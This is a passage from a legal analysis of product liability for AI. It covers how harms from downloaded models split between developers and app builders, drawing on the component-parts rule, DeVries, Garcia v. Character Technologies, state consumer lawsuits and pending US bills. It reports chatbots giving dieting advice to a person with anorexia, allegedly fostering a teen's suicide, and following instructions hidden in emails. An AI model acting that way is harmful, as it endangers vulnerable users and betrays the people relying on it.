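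It is harder to say whether a model with a published gap is defective in itself. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. CAISI's comparisons could help a claimant here, because they show how much better other models did on the same test. The developer would reply that its model is sound for many purposes and that the builder chose the wrong one. Which argument is stronger probably depends on the gap:

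| Documented gap | Case against the model developer | Case against the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with plainly malicious requests | Strong if similar models refuse, since few products need this ability | It could have filtered the requests |
| Follows instructions hidden in emails | Fair if the developer promoted the model for use in agents | Strong if the app could send messages unsupervised |
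| Confuses daily and weekly doses | Weak for a general model | Strong if the app offers health advice |
| Talks about sex with children | Weak if the developer warned against unsupervised use by children | Strong, since the builder chose the audience |

A missing warning can also make a model defective. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a California jury instruction with notes, quotes a ruling that protects a supplier only if the part has no manufacturing, design or warning defect. A developer that finds a serious gap and hides it would therefore have trouble using the component-parts rule. A developer that publishes the gap improves its own position and weakens the builder's.

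The second situation should rarely arise with a free download. According to the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a part is not by itself substantial participation, so publishing a setup guide shouldn't be enough. A developer whose engineers choose the model for a customer, fine-tune it and help design the app would be much more exposed to liability.

Section 5 covers businesses that sell "or otherwise distribute" components, so a company that gives its model weights away may still be covered. A university group could more easily argue that it isn't in the business of distributing components.

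### Warnings about a required part

A builder may have to warn users about a danger in its model even if the model came from someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court took this approach in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a case about Navy ships. Several companies sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to work, though the Navy often added the asbestos later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn the veterans.

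The equipment makers argued that they were not responsible for a part they hadn't supplied. The appeals court had ruled for the families under a rule that covered any foreseeable combination of products. The Supreme Court rejected both the makers' argument and the appeals court's rule. It held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe users will realise the danger.

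The decision applies only to maritime law, though state courts can borrow its reasoning. A typical AI builder has a weaker defence than the equipment makers because it installs the model itself. A closer parallel to those makers is a desktop companion app that comes without a model and asks each user to download one. If the app recommends a model that tests have shown to encourage self-harm, its builder could hardly say that the user added the dangerous part. The duty is less clear if the app works with hundreds of models and recommends none.

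Users are unlikely to realise that a particular model mixes up weekly and daily doses, and the builder is usually the only company that can tell them. The court observed that a product's maker knows the finished product, while a parts maker may know only that its part could go into many different products. It did not rule out a duty for parts makers in some circumstances. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* explains that under section 5 a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own part.

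### Telling the buyer and leaving the rest to them

A supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn by informing a knowledgeable buyer and relying on that buyer to warn others. Lawyers call this the sophisticated intermediary or informed buyer doctrine. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court required the supplier to have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. Selling to a buyer who knew about the danger was not enough.

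The developer of an open model can easily show that it published a warning, but would have more trouble showing that it reasonably relied on an anonymous downloader to pass the warning on. The downloader might be a hospital supplier or a fifteen-year-old. A licence that requires builders to pass on specific warnings would help, as would a record of who accepted it. A general sentence in a model card about testing before deployment would help less.

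Cardozo described an older case, *Loop v. Litchfield*, that looks even better for developers. The maker of a small wheel for a circular saw pointed out a defect to a buyer, who wanted a cheap article and accepted the risk. The buyer later leased out the machine, and the wheel broke after five years. The court held that the wheel's maker was not liable to the lessee. A free model with a published safety gap looks similar to the cheap wheel. But Cardozo thought the danger in *Loop* could hardly have been imminent, because the wheel lasted five years, so the case is less helpful to a developer whose model fails in its first week.

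None of this helps the builder. If the developer proves that it clearly warned the builder, it also proves that the builder knew about the safety gap.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and real people. He became deeply attached to one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His parents noticed him withdrawing and took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

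Character Technologies had developed its own model rather than downloading one, though by mid-2025 it was also using models that others had trained. The lawsuit still matters to builders who use downloaded models because many of the faults it alleged were in the app.

On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* could go ahead. At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it made no finding about what caused her son's death.

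The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that its output consisted of ideas and words, which US courts generally don't treat as products. The court held that the app was a product for claims about design defects but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and lacking ways to report problems and exclude indecent content. The EU's highest court drew a similar distinction in the horseradish case, but the Florida court made it easier for claimants to sue over harmful conversations, reasoning that these "were only possible" because of the alleged design defects.

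If the app ran on an open model, the builder would make all three of those design choices. The gym chain with the coaching app couldn't blame a model developer for its own failure to check ages.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave users a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. The court let them raise their users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. A builder that writes detailed scripts for its characters might have a better argument, since a person chose what those characters express. But claiming more of the output as its own expression would also make it harder for the builder to blame the model.

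On negligence, the court held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. The same reasoning would cover the gym's app. Its owners would struggle to argue that bad dieting advice was unforeseeable, because a chatbot has given such advice before. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal post, quotes an account of a health nonprofit that shut down its eating-disorder chatbot after it told a person with anorexia how to cut calories.

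### Google as the maker of a part

Garcia alleged that Google was liable as a component maker because the founders had developed the underlying model at Google, Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing services. The court let the claim proceed, relying on both halves of section 5. Garcia's lawyer called it "historic" that Google could be liable in this way, while Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

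In the passage most useful to developers of open models, the court wrote that if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, an earlier Google model, and that Google had made this technology public, she had not alleged that Google supplied a component. The court cited a case in which a generic drug maker had copied another company's label.

A developer of open weights will probably quote this passage, but it doesn't fit the developer's situation very well. A builder that downloads Qwen is running Alibaba's part inside its product, whereas a company that reads about a technique and builds its own model has copied an idea. The passage would protect researchers who publish a method much better than companies that publish a finished model.

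Google's involvement also went far beyond a free release. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes how Character.AI spun out of Google, and how Google later licensed the company's technology and hired key engineers from it. According to the complaint, the deal was worth $2.7 billion. An open-model developer with no such ties should find it easier to get a similar claim dismissed, at least if the claim rests on substantial participation.

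The court also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge and substantial help, and routine business services don't count. Garcia alleged that Google tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A host that rents the same servers to everyone is therefore fairly safe, unlike one that customises its service for a companion app it knows to be dangerous.

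### Settlement and later lawsuits

No higher court reviewed the ruling. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review, and the case settled before trial. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported an agreement "in principle" in January 2026. The agreement included Character.AI, its founders and Google, and also covered four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not immediately obtain the terms. Other courts can follow the May 2025 order but don't have to.

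US courts are now facing the same questions about ChatGPT. In a group of California cases, OpenAI has called it a "software based service", and the National Law Review expects appeal courts to take up the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product before the end of the decade. In April 2026, a federal judge let a separate lawsuit over two deaths proceed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned overlap with state cases, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

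State governments can avoid the product question by using consumer protection law. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, alleging that it told parents the app was safe for minors while its age checks and content filters were easy to bypass. According to the complaint, one child mentioned more than 50 times that she intended to die by suicide, and the app never connected her with help or told her parents. In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers who defend companies in such investigations predicted that other states would copy the approach. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate lawsuits with long identical passages.

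These lawsuits target companies that trained their own models, but a state could use the same theory against a builder. If a toymaker advertises its bear as safe for children, but a published test found the model inside unsuitable for them, a state can check the toymaker's claim against the test. As in the FTC's Log4j warning, using a free component would not excuse the company.

### Statutes and bills

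Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The gym therefore can't defend itself in California by saying that the chatbot acted on its own. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and someone else's share of the fault. The law applies to both developers and builders, so it doesn't shift liability from one to the other.

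The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defective design or missing warnings. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. This would shift liability towards model developers, except where a builder had altered the model. A builder that fine-tunes a model could easily be liable as a developer, and one that designs a whole app might count as that app's developer even without changing the model.

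The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could weaken the "as is" clause in an open model's licence. It would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to accept lawsuits. At present, a builder that wants a Chinese developer to contribute to damages may struggle even to serve it with court papers.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would move liability the other way. It would protect a developer from civil claims over errors its AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of the model's intended behavior, and document its known limitations and failure modes. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. If a hospital doctor relied on an AI-drafted note with a wrong dose, the claim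 would fall mainly on the doctor. The bill would not protect the gym, because its members aren't professionals.

The RISE Act would reward developers for publishing safety gaps, which builders need to know about. But publishing a weakness takes much less work than fixing it, and full immunity could leave a developer with little reason to do more. A smaller reward, such as protection only from claims about missing warnings, would still give developers some reason to design safer models.

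The autumn 2026 proposal from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as upcoming legislation on the morning of 1 October. That evening, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two senators had introduced it. A builder running an agent on an open model would probably be an operator. The developer would also remain exposed to liability, even though it can't switch off a downloaded copy, so the bill could discourage open releases more than closed ones.

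Broader federal proposals are also circulating. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, possibly including AB 316. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers an October House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

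| Measure | Stage | Effect on developer and builder |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Neither can blame the AI's autonomy |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | More liability for developers, and for builders that modify models |
| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025 | Less for developers that publish limitations, more for professional users |
| Hawley–Murphy proposal | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Liability for both over hacking by agents |
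| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported September 2026 | Duty of care for AI firms, state AI laws overridden |
| House draft | Floated October 2026 | Easier claims against developers |

Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay?

The best argument for making builders liable is that they control the product and know how people will use it. The gym knows that its members want to lose weight, and it can quickly add a filter. Courts have given similar reasons for not holding parts makers liable. In one decision quoted in *Davis*, the court warned that parts makers would otherwise have to hire experts to review every customer's plans, and that the cost and "stifled innovation" would outweigh the benefit of giving injured people another company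 to sue.

Builders can test a model by asking it questions, even though they can't inspect its billions of weights to find the ones that produce bad advice. Buick likewise only had to carry out simple tests, not understand the chemistry of wood. The objection that builders have little insight into the model is much stronger for a weakness that nobody has found, such as a hidden trigger planted during training. A builder wouldn't normally be liable for that weakness under negligence law, but could be under strict liability.

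Control is also a poor guide to who should fix a gap that thousands of products share. Suppose 1,000 builders use the same model, a filter would cost each of them $30,000, and the developer could fix the model equally well for $2 million. The filters would cost $30 million altogether. The developer's fix is cheaper as long as at least 67 builders switch to the new version. If the gap matters in only 20 builders' products, their filters are cheaper, at $600,000 in total. On these figures, the developer should pay to fix general weaknesses, and builders should deal with those that matter only in their own products.

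A more serious objection is that many builders have few assets. Suppose a company with $200,000 faces a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million injury. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so a $30,000 filter that prevents the injury is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $2,000 a year. Liability gives it almost no reason to buy the filter, and the injured person would recover at most 4% of the loss.

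Compulsory insurance would solve much of this problem. Insurers would have to cover the whole claim, so they would charge far more to insure an app without a filter and would have good reason to read the published tests. But insurance might be expensive or unavailable for new kinds of apps, which would keep some useful products off the market along with the dangerous ones.

The alternative is to let injured people claim from the developer too. In *DeVries*, the families sued the equipment makers partly because the asbestos companies were bankrupt. With AI, the builder is often a small company using a rich developer's model. But some developers are university groups or small non-profits, and making them guarantee every product built on their work could end free releases that benefit many people.

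John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects to strict liability for AI altogether. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that it assumes courts can weigh its full consequences and could discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. His concern about benefits is reasonable, because the maker of a health app that prevents ten heart attacks isn't paid for preventing them but can still be sued over one injury. His point about courts is less convincing, because negligence requires a judge or jury to decide which precautions were worth their cost, whereas strict liability leaves more of that decision to the company, which usually knows more.

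Traynor thought it fair to hold both Ford and its dealer strictly liable because they could adjust the cost between them "in the course of their continuing business relationship". A builder and the developer of a downloaded model usually have no relationship beyond a licence that disclaims all liability. The builder will generally have to pay for the developer's mistakes as well as its own, unless the law gives it a claim that the licence can't remove.
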